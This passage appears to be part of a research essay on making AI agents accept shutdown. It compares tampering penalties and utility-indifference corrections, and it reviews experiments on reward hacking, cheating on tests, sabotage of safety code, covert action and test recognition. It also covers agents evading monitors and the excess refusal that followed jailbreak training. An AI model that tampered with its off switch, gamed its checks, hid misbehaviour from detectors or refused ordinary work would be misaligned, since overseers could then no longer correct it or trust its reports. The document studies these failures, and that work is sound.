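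**reward for the shutdown state ≥ reward for the recurring state × V**

Suppose the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9 and can stay in the recurring state from the next step onwards. Then V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the learned rewards are 12 for the shutdown state and 1 for the recurring state, shutdown is worth 12 and carrying on is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 120, so the agent avoids shutdown. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swapped function fits the training data as well as the original.

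The same swap works for every recurring state with V above 1. With n such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour carrying on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half when n = 1 and 90% when n = 9. The share can grow as the agent becomes more patient, because more states then have V above 1.

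Two of the proof's assumptions fit penalty training poorly. The first is that every learned reward is zero or more, but an agent might well represent a penalty as a negative reward. Suppose it has learned a reward of −1 for shutdown and −5 for each visit to a state it can reach only by tampering. With V = 10, shutdown is worth −1 and carrying on is worth −50. After the swap they are worth −5 and −10, so the agent still shuts down. The second assumption is that the agent has never visited the shutdown state or any other state within reach, but developers who train an agent to accept shutdown will normally have shut it down many times. If the agent treats a new shutdown like the earlier ones, its reward for shutting down can't be swapped.

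This count supports a prediction only if the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible function, an assumption Thorstad rejects with the albino snake. Krakovna and Kramar themselves call it a simplification and would like to see it relaxed. Thorstad adds that an agent with experience of stop requests may work out that it should honour an unfamiliar one, particularly if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons. He grants that performance in new situations is imperfect. He also accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but denies that the theorem gives any reason to think so.

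Thorstad's objection seems decisive against using n/(n + 1) as a forecast, but more than one goal can still be compatible with an agent's training. If the agent has met only the practised route, "leave the switch alone" and "avoid that route" both fit its training perfectly, and which goal it adopts depends on which the network learns more readily. Learning general features doesn't guarantee that it adopts the right one. The CoinRun agent could play well in a new layout but still pursued the wrong goal. This ambiguity isn't specific to penalties, since the theorem doesn't depend on the kind of reward used in training. Whether structural designs leave similar gaps is a separate question.

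### Telling a detector-avoider from a narrow learner

An agent that takes the new route may be a detector-avoider, which games the specification by learning where the penalty applies and tampering only where it doesn't. Or it may be a narrow learner, which has acquired a real aversion to the tampering it met in training. In that case its goal has misgeneralised, because its concept of tampering doesn't include the new route.

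If the agent tampers in a way the detector misses, developers can't tell from this which lesson it learned, because both kinds of agent would do it. They could learn more by changing what the detector covers and telling the agent about the change. The table gives the expected behaviour, assuming that tampering would help with the task and that the agent believes what it is told.

| Situation | Broad aversion to tampering | Detector-avoider | Narrow learner |
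|---|---|---|---|
| Practised route, detector off | Leaves the switch alone | Tampers | Leaves the switch alone |
| New route, detector always catches it | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone | Tampers |
| New route, detector never catches it | Leaves the switch alone | Tampers | Tampers |

Developers could also offer the agent two unfamiliar routes that work equally well. One takes 1 unit of effort and always sets off the detector, and the other takes 2 units and never does. A narrow learner has no aversion to either, so it takes the easier one, expecting to gain 4 rather than 3. A detector-avoider expects to lose 6 on the easier route, so it takes the harder one. Extra effort to avoid detection is good evidence that the agent is taking the detector into account.

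These tests depend on what the agent believes. A capable detector-avoider may suspect that a detector described as off is still running, and so behave like an agent with a broad aversion to tampering. Developers would have to vary the evidence the agent sees, such as by showing it many episodes in which tampering goes unpenalised. But training on those episodes would teach the agent to tamper, so developers should not update the policy during the test.

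An agent may also resist because it has misunderstood its instructions. Thorstad describes a shutdown test in which some leading models kept working on a list of problems after being warned that requesting the next one would shut them down. When a team at DeepMind explicitly told three leading models to shut themselves down by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. Developers should therefore check that the agent understands its instructions before looking for either lesson.

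The remedy depends on why the agent switched methods. If it learned to avoid only the kinds of tampering it was penalised for, it needs more varied, correctly labelled examples of tampering. If it learned to avoid the detector, more examples from the same detector may only make it better at predicting when the penalty applies, so its developers need to improve the detector or reduce what the agent gains by staying on.

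## What experiments on specification gaming show about penalties

Experiments can partly answer whether an agent penalised for one way of tampering with its off-switch will also avoid other ways. Researchers have mostly studied this through specification gaming in general, by training a model against one kind of cheating and then testing it on a kind left out of training. The results are mixed and depend a good deal on how varied the training was and how much cheating it missed.

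For years the main evidence was a list of about 60 cases that Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent that earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course went round in circles hitting the same ones. In a third case, people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object.

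The hand is the closest of the three to a detector-avoider, since its reward depended only on a human's judgement. But a list like this can't give a failure rate. Contributors submit agents that cheated, and nobody counts the agents with similar rewards that did what their designers wanted, so 60 failures could come from a hundred agents or a hundred thousand. The three cases also cover only the original reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better Lego reward would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the blue block, and that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. They don't say what the arm did after someone added them, which is the result that matters for penalties.

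### Retraining on the early cheats

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a language model that learns small cheats goes on to larger ones. They trained an AI assistant on a sequence of tasks whose rewards it could game. In the first, it earned reward by giving answers that matched users' politics. Later tasks rewarded it for undeserved praise, then for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last task, which they used only for testing, the model could edit the code that computed its reward.

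After the whole sequence, the model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In 7 of the 45 it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

The researchers then retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, which made reward tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the gameable tasks did not prevent tampering either. The effect of the retraining therefore spread partly from flattery to something as different as editing code. Purely narrow learning would not have had this effect.

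This is weak evidence for a general rule. The rates are so low that any comparison rests on a few dozen events, and the researchers designed the sequence to lead towards tampering. They also retrained the model after it had learned the later cheats, so the retraining tested whether correcting mild cases can undo a habit that already extends to serious ones. Most developers would instead start penalising tampering before any habit formed.

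### A penalty for editing the tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct penalty. A language model must combine a few numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files. One states the puzzle and has a space for the answer, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. The model earns a reward of 1 if the check passes, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the checker to accept anything. The researchers also worked out whether each answer was really correct, but did not include this in the reward.

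The penalty experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Reinforcement learning alone hadn't taught it to cheat. But after it was fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating, the same reinforcement learning produced a model that cheated in 96% of its final tests, nearly always by rewriting the checker. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples always changed the target instead, so the examples seem to have taught the larger model a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to do it.

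The penalty reduced the reward for a detected cheat by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The model also kept improving at the real puzzle.

After training, the researchers gave the model ordinary programming problems from two public collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, and showed it some of the tests. The model could no longer gain from cheating in quite the same way, and it now cheated by writing programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests without computing them. On HumanEval, 3% of its passing solutions were cheats before this training, 38% after reinforcement learning without a penalty, and 15% after reinforcement learning with the penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, the share was 14% without the penalty and 3% with it.

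Penalising one method of cheating therefore also reduced another that the penalty did not cover. This counts against a strong version of the nearest unblocked strategy argument, on which the model should have switched to whatever the penalty left open. The protection was only partial, though, because the model still cheated five times as often on HumanEval as it had before training.

The detector probably contributed a lot to this result. In the number puzzle, a model can cheat only by editing something it should have left alone, and a simple comparison of the files before and after catches every such edit, so no cheat went undetected and earned full reward during training. As argued earlier, an agent is most likely to learn the general restriction under these conditions.

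The size of the penalty is more surprising. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the payoffs under each penalty were:

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty 0.25 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats without solving it | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fails honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned more reward than honest failure, so a model that couldn't solve a puzzle still gained by tampering. But under the update rule given earlier, an act becomes rarer whenever it earns less than the policy's average, and the training method compared eight attempts at each puzzle. With a penalty of 0.75, cheating became rarer on any puzzle where those attempts averaged more than 0.25. Two honest solutions and six honest failures average exactly 0.25. The penalty could therefore reduce cheating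 without deterring every cheat, because the model often had an honest way to earn more.

The researchers tried other remedies on the same model. Telling it in the prompt not to touch the checker suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did, but the model's real success rate settled near 40% with mild wording and fell to zero with strict wording. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles.

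That last result suggests that the penalty may be much less effective against an established tendency to cheat. The fine-tuned model hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began, so the penalty kept a weak tendency from growing. The penalty results also come from a single small model, whose cheating was open and finished within one reply. On the programming problems, a second model judged what counted as cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

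### A penalty that moved the problem elsewhere

Penalties can also make a neighbouring fault worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small open model, on scores from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted a charge for length:

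**reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens ÷ 100**

Raising λ, which sets the size of the penalty, from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, as intended. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training with λ at 0 changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

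This probably happened because hedging takes words and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, so a penalty on length made hedging even less rewarding. Not every measure got worse, since the model was no more likely to give in when a user disagreed with it. A long answer is also not a form of misconduct. But the penalty clearly achieved its stated aim while the reward's other faults had more influence on the model, and a developer who had measured only length would have called it a success.

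Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can't establish whether the correction will work, even if developers know the true value of every answer. They construct four cases with identical scores on that set, differing only in the model that training starts from. The correction works in the first case, works but shifts some of the bias elsewhere in the second, does harm through that shift in the third, and overshoots in the fourth, lowering the true reward. The scores don't reveal these differences because training changes which answers the model gives. The researchers show that testing the models after training does reveal them, provided developers also measure the other features that might have changed.

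The same problem would arise with an off switch. Developers could run a new penalty over last month's logs and confirm that it flags every act of tampering in them, but those logs show only what the old agent did. They would need to train an agent on the penalty and then look for other kinds of tampering. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for biased rewards and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

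One possible reason *Countdown-Code* had much better results than the length penalty is that it penalised cheating itself, and a model that stopped cheating could still earn full reward by solving puzzles. The length penalty applied to a feature only loosely connected with bad answers, and the reward model continued to reward unwarranted confidence. For an off switch, this favours penalties tied closely to resisting shutdown over penalties on some indirect sign of it, such as any edit to a system file, although indirect signs are much easier to detect.

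### Safety training and the kind of task

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating in coding tasks that the company used for its own training. They chose tasks with known loopholes and gave a model information about how to exploit them. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the coding reward had not encouraged. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts.

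The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards a model for good conduct when it answers chat-style requests. The model behaved well on similar requests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it had to take a series of actions with tools. Lamparth and colleagues mention this result as another case of a correction that succeeds when tested on prompts like those used in training. The model also resembles the narrow learner described earlier, except that the limit on its good behaviour was the type of task, not the method of misbehaving. Safety training on a wider range of tasks worked better, as did preventing the model from cheating in the first place.

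One remedy, called inoculation prompting, left the reward unchanged but added a line to the training prompt that told the model exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The usual explanation is that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens other bad behaviour. On this account, the model doesn't associate cheating with bad character when the instructions permit it.

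One independent test reproduced the effect, but another did not. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They then scored each trained model for misbehaviour on ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat scored higher than models that didn't. With an inoculating prompt, models cheated just as much but scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tested.

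Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the permissive view of cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and held to that view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents, though there were only four or five runs of each kind and a single base model. A penalised agent that speaks sincerely against tampering might likewise have learned less from its training than its answers suggest.

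These results suggest that undetected tampering does more harm than the earlier tables showed. In those tables, it earned the agent a few units of reward and became more common. If tampering with the switch generalises like cheating on code, rewarding an act that the agent understands to be forbidden could also make it behave worse in general. Penalties may strengthen this effect, since they are one way an agent learns that tampering is forbidden. This is an inference that none of these studies tested. Inoculation is also an awkward remedy for off-switch tampering, because developers would have to tell the agent during training that it may resist shutdown, then trust it not to do so once the prompt is removed.

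### Training that reached unfamiliar cases

The most favourable large result comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. They gave the models written principles, the first of which forbade covert action and strategic deception. They trained the models to reason about these principles before acting, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for following the principles.

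The researchers tested the models on a broad set of situations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. Both reductions are about thirtyfold, far larger than the improvement on HumanEval in *Countdown-Code*.

However, the models often recognised that they were being tested and said so in their written reasoning. The researchers showed that this recognition made the models act covertly less often, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

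Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training changed only how often it recognises one. For the rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests it had previously missed. That seems too high, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real. It is harder to say how much would survive in ordinary use, because the researchers had no test that the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary use.

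As well as penalising the models, this training gave them a stated principle to reason from, so they didn't have to infer one from which acts lost reward. Stuart Armstrong's robot faces a harder problem because it has to work out what a list of patches is for. The study therefore supports teaching a restriction in words as well as penalising breaches of it, which developers of language-model agents can easily do. It provides weaker support for penalties alone.

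In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five tests of one misbehaviour. A further test was hidden from the agents. For all ten kinds, the method that scored best on the visible tests also improved the model on the hidden one. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size.

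One of the visible tests for reward hacking came from Denison and colleagues' checklist task. The hidden test used text-adventure games in which a player can gain points by acting unethically. Training a model of only 2 billion parameters against cheating on one kind of task therefore improved its conduct on a rather different kind.

The most useful result for penalties comes from a follow-up experiment in which the agents worked against a single test of prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Three teams each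 worked against a different test and made good progress on it, but their average change on the tests they hadn't seen was close to zero.

Optimising against a single test also rewarded methods that made the model refuse more. On one jailbreak test, the methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while the acceptable ones closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. An agent under a broad tampering penalty might similarly avoid the server restart along with the sabotage, and a test that covered only sabotage would give it a perfect score.

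The main result provides limited evidence about new routes. The researchers chose each hidden test to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, as separate mechanisms, and did not expect a fix for one to fix the other. Most of the methods trained a model on good answers it had produced itself, or on comparisons between good and bad ones, rather than subtracting reward for bad behaviour as it occurred. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, where an agent would have new opportunities to benefit from misbehaving.

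In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fixing one failure can worsen another, so the researchers had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model.

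### Cheating in a 2026 model

Models still cheat often enough to distort measurements of what they can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

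METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised it to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours. The 71-hour estimate had a wide range of uncertainty, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding attempts left several of the long tasks with no data. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

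This evaluation tested a finished model, so it can't show what any particular penalty did. It does show that the problem in the 2020 catalogue persists in a far more capable system. It also shows how much can depend on the detector, since anyone penalising cheating in training must first make the same judgements that changed METR's estimate from 11 hours to 270. Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that penalising detected cheating could reduce it to its level before training, but that models can also learn to evade the monitor.

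### What carries over to an off switch

None of these experiments penalised tampering with an off switch, so any lesson for shutdown is an extrapolation. The best-supported lesson is that varied training generalises better. Training against one test of prompt injection or jailbreaks produced almost no general improvement, while training against several improved behaviour on unseen tests. Safety training at Anthropic also improved when it covered more kinds of task. This supports penalising many dissimilar kinds of tampering. Developers should also leave some kinds out of training and use them for testing. If the agent avoids those kinds too, and still restarts the server when it should, that is reasonable evidence of a broad aversion to tampering.

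Chen and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about tampering by a different mechanism, because its hidden tests varied the setting but kept the mechanism fixed. An agent that has learned not to delete the stop script may well leave a differently named script alone on another operating system. But persuading the operator not to use the script looks more like a separate mechanism, and detectors are worst at catching that kind of tampering. The detector in *Countdown-Code* caught every cheat in training, but comparing files can't reveal that a progress report was misleading.

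Small residual rates also matter more for shutdown, because an agent that disables its off switch may leave nobody able to correct it, while a bad result from a model that cheats on a coding problem can be thrown away. At the 0.4% rate that remained for o3, an agent with 1,000 independent opportunities to tamper would have about a 98% chance of doing so at least once. Real opportunities are not independent, and covert actions in a test are not switch tampering, but a thirtyfold improvement could still leave tampering far too common for the off switch to be reliable.

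*Countdown-Code* differs most from the shutdown case in what the agent gives up by behaving well. An honest solution earned as much as a cheat even without a penalty, so the model gained nothing by cheating on puzzles it could solve, and it had less reason to cheat as its arithmetic improved. An agent facing shutdown has more to lose by stopping as it gets better at its task, so a larger penalty is needed to deter tampering.

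## Correction terms that make shutdown worth as much as continuing

Instead of an ever larger penalty, a correction term pays the agent on shutdown for what it loses by stopping.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, rigged with explosives that a person can detonate. The explosives offer little safety, because the AI could take control of the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do either. Armstrong's method takes an event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement that can set off the explosives, and shifts the value the AI gives one outcome until its average matches the other's. Developers need access to the AI's values to do this, but they don't need to understand them.

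In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) applied correction terms to a shutdown button. They rejected penalties because an agent would keep searching for gaps in them, and they wanted an agent that never starts searching. They compared adding a penalty to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

### Why the chance of a press drops out

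In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. It earns a normal reward if nobody presses and a shutdown reward if somebody does. Soares and colleagues first tried a fixed payment for shutting down. They proved that too low a payment gives the agent a reason to prevent the press, and too high a payment gives it a reason to cause one. They then replaced the fixed payment with a correction that depends on what the agent did first:

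**correction = expected normal reward if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if somebody presses**

The first part compensates the agent for what it loses by stopping. The second takes away whatever it expects to earn after the press. Let *p* be the chance of a press after a given action, *N* the expected normal reward if nobody presses, and *S* the expected shutdown reward if somebody does. The agent's expected total then simplifies in four lines:

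1. The total is (1 − *p*) × *N* + *p* × (*S* + correction).
2. Putting in the correction gives (1 − *p*) × *N* + *p* × (*S* + *N* − *S*).
3. The two *S* terms cancel, which leaves (1 − *p*) × *N* + *p* × *N*.
4. The weights add up to 1, so the total is *N*.

This total no longer depends on the chance of a press. The derivation doesn't depend on how the agent changed that chance, so it covers a cut cable, a misleading email and any method that nobody has thought of. An agent that maximises this total won't give up any normal reward to make a press more or less likely.

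In the base case, *N* is 10 and *S* is 0, so the correction is 10. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and tampering is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent loses 1 by tampering.

The correction discourages tampering only weakly during training. Suppose the agent tampers in one episode out of ten, so its average reward is 9.9. By the update rule given earlier, the update on tampering is 0.1 × (9 − 9.9) = −0.09, compared with −0.54 under the penalty of 10. But the correction discourages every way of tampering that the agent tries and that lowers its reward, including those that no detector would notice.

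### A correction of the wrong size

The derivation needs the correction to be exact, and developers can only estimate it. Suppose they set it at 7 instead of 10. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, and tampering is still worth 9. The incentive has returned, at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. A route that costs 2 still loses the agent 0.5. In general,

**gain from tampering = shortfall × fall in press probability − cost**

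An overshoot is a negative shortfall, and it rewards the agent for causing shutdown. The table shows what the agent gains by preventing the press through a route that lowers its reward by 1 or 2, and by making the press certain through one that lowers its reward by 1.

| Correction | Prevent the press, cost 1 | Prevent the press, cost 2 | Cause the press, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | −6 |
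| 7 (3 too low) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 (exact) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 13 (3 too high) | −2.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

The agent in the bottom row wants to be off, which can be dangerous even though it makes the agent easy to turn off. Soares and colleagues point out that if the agent can't reach its own button, it might do something harmful on purpose so that people press it.

For the tampering route that reduces reward by 1, the correction can fall short by up to 2 before tampering produces a net gain. That margin stays the same however much continuing is worth. If continuing is worth 1,000 units, an estimate that is 1% too low leaves a shortfall of 10, and tampering gains 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, the same as in the base case with no remedy.

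Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, used a simulated car factory to show that the correction has to be the right size. The agent running the factory earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. It earns 1 for each electric car throughout. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can divert a tenth of its output into lobbying for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbied for a later press. Holtman then corrected the reward for electric cars built after the press, trying several values. The lobbying stopped when the reward was 2, but the agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5.

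In Holtman's design, the agent calculates the correction itself when the off-switch is pressed, an idea he credits to Armstrong. This eliminated the lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power in his comparison. However, his agent has perfect foresight, so the simulation tests the logic of the correction but not whether anyone could estimate it.

### Keeping the switch in working order

An agent that doesn't care whether somebody presses the shutdown button has little reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt when somebody presses the button, but it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so.

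This happens even if the shutdown reward punishes runaway machines severely. Suppose that machines that keep running would lower the shutdown reward from 0 to −100. Because the correction subtracts the expected shutdown reward, the correction rises from 10 to 110. Being shut down is still worth 10, so the agent expects full compensation for the damage. For the same reason, it won't try to preserve its own response to the button when it rewrites its code or starts new processes.

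Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix because two of their requirements conflict. They wanted the agent to pursue its task exactly as if there were no button, but also to spend effort keeping the button effective.

Holtman replies that the problem comes partly from a model in which nothing can alter the agent's reward function. In his version, the function is stored inside the world, where the agent or anything else can change it. The agent judges each possible change by its current reward function, so it usually avoids becoming an agent that would behave differently. In a simulation, it refused an offer of four free petrol cars to delete its correction term but accepted an offer of six. With an added penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

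That protects the reward function but not the equipment the agent will need after the press. In another run, a fault was going to disable electric production after the changeover, and the agent wouldn't give up even one petrol car to prevent it. Holtman therefore added a second term, which subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent pursuing only the post-press reward could no longer reach a minimum score. The term applies whether or not anyone has pressed the button, so it gives the agent no reason to change when the press happens. With this term, the agent gave up some petrol car production to prevent the fault. It also chose to build a second assembly line that it could stop, whereas before it had no preference between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one at the same price.

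The added term is a penalty, and like other penalties it can miss behaviour it wasn't written to cover. The reward after the button press counts finished cars, so it wouldn't change if a sub-agent kept making petrol engines. Holtman suggests penalising every sub-agent that the main agent can't stop, but then somebody has to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes. A correction term can remove the motive to resist without a list of forbidden acts, but giving the agent a motive to maintain the switch in this way requires part of that list again.

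### Interference that costs nothing

If an agent can disable its off switch without losing any reward, an exact correction leaves the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. Holtman let his agent press the button or permanently disable it at the third step, and varied how many cars the agent would build in that step if it did either. The agent left the button alone when either act reduced the step's output by 1%, and was indifferent between pressing, disabling and doing neither when output stayed the same. When either act raised output by 1%, leaving the button alone was no longer among the agent's best options.

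The last case could arise in ordinary work. Suppose the agent that cleans up data on a server finds that the process listening for the stop command uses a little memory, and that the job runs faster without it. The agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown, but it has a reason to close the process, and the correction gives it no reason not to. A penalty for touching the stop script would at least give it a reason to leave the process running, if the detector registered the change.

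Thornley observes that indifference is always this fragile, because any improvement to one of two equally good options makes the agent prefer it. He contrasts indifference with a preferential gap, in which the agent also prefers neither option but may still prefer neither after one is slightly improved.

Holtman proposes making interference difficult. The agent could be built to work only while it receives regular signed messages from an operations centre, so that silence counts as pressing the off switch. It would then have to break the encryption or attack the centre to keep itself running, and an agent with an exact correction gains nothing from that effort. This deals well with technical interference but less well with persuasion, because the agent may need almost no effort to write a few reassuring sentences to the staff who send the messages.

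The correction may also need protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) note in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that, in their version, an agent could delete the correction without changing its expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less of the later reward than the exact formula requires. If that reward is positive, the agent would then lose a little by deleting the correction. But it would also gain a little by causing the changeover, so this gain would have to stay below the reward it gives up in doing so.

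### Planning for a world without a press

The derivation ends with *N*, the expected reward if nobody presses the off switch, so the agent plans as if nobody will. Holtman's agent could predict the press exactly, yet in the last step before it, the agent stopped production to build a better petrol line, which it never used. A data-cleaning agent with the same reward might start a five-hour copy at 4:55, even though it knows the operator stops it at 5:00 every day. It would have no incentive to leave the database in a usable state.

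Armstrong and O'Rourke treat this kind of "effective disbelief" as a tool that developers may sometimes want. For an off switch it is mostly a drawback, because people would like an agent to prepare for being stopped. The drawback is also hard to separate from the benefit, because the agent ignores the chance of a press when it plans its work for the same reason that it won't give anything up to change that chance.

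The 2015 formula also gives the agent a reason to tie shutdown to bad outcomes, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it simply watches. Suppose it instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent that amount after tails as well, so it expects 10 overall. The agent builds the arm because of what an unpressed button would then imply about the coin. An agent that can't reach its button might get the same result by committing to do something destructive whenever its work goes badly, so that people press it.

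Basing the correction on the state in which the press occurs remedies this defect. After tails, carrying on would earn nothing, so the correction is 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Holtman's correction does this by comparing the value of carrying on from the current state with the value of switching to the shutdown reward there. The four-line derivation still holds for each state separately.

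Armstrong's original formula averaged over outcomes that shared a history up to the event, so it divides zero by zero if the agent makes one outcome impossible. He therefore preferred to tie the method to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change. By contrast, the agent might be able to influence a person's decision to press a button.

### Indifference in the learning rule

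Some learning algorithms get a similar result without an explicit correction term. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside earns little reward, although the person never meant to change its task.

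Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and not as a feature of the world. For a while, the robot follows a policy that someone else has chosen. Whether it learns to avoid such episodes depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. Two standard algorithms both move the estimate for an action towards

**reward just received + discount × value of the next action**

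Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best next action available, even if the agent doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including one forced by an interruption.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10, a forced stop is worth 0, interruptions happen half the time and there is no discounting. Q-learning values leaving the switch alone at 10, because carrying on is always the best next action. Sarsa values it at 5, the average of the two outcomes. Both value disabling the switch at 9, so Sarsa learns to disable it and Q-learning doesn't. Q-learning's figures are the same as in the base case with an exact correction, and Sarsa's are the same as in the base case without one.

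According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, Sarsa can ignore an interruption if it is given a correction equal to the learning rate times the discount times the difference in value between the action the agent would have taken and the one it was forced to take. Q-learning needs no correction because its estimate never uses the forced action.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning chooses as if nobody will interrupt it again, but only in the limit of endless training. The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions must also fail some of the time, with a chance of success that rises slowly towards 1, or they could prevent the agent from exploring. They state that standard Sarsa lacks this property but that a simple change provides it.

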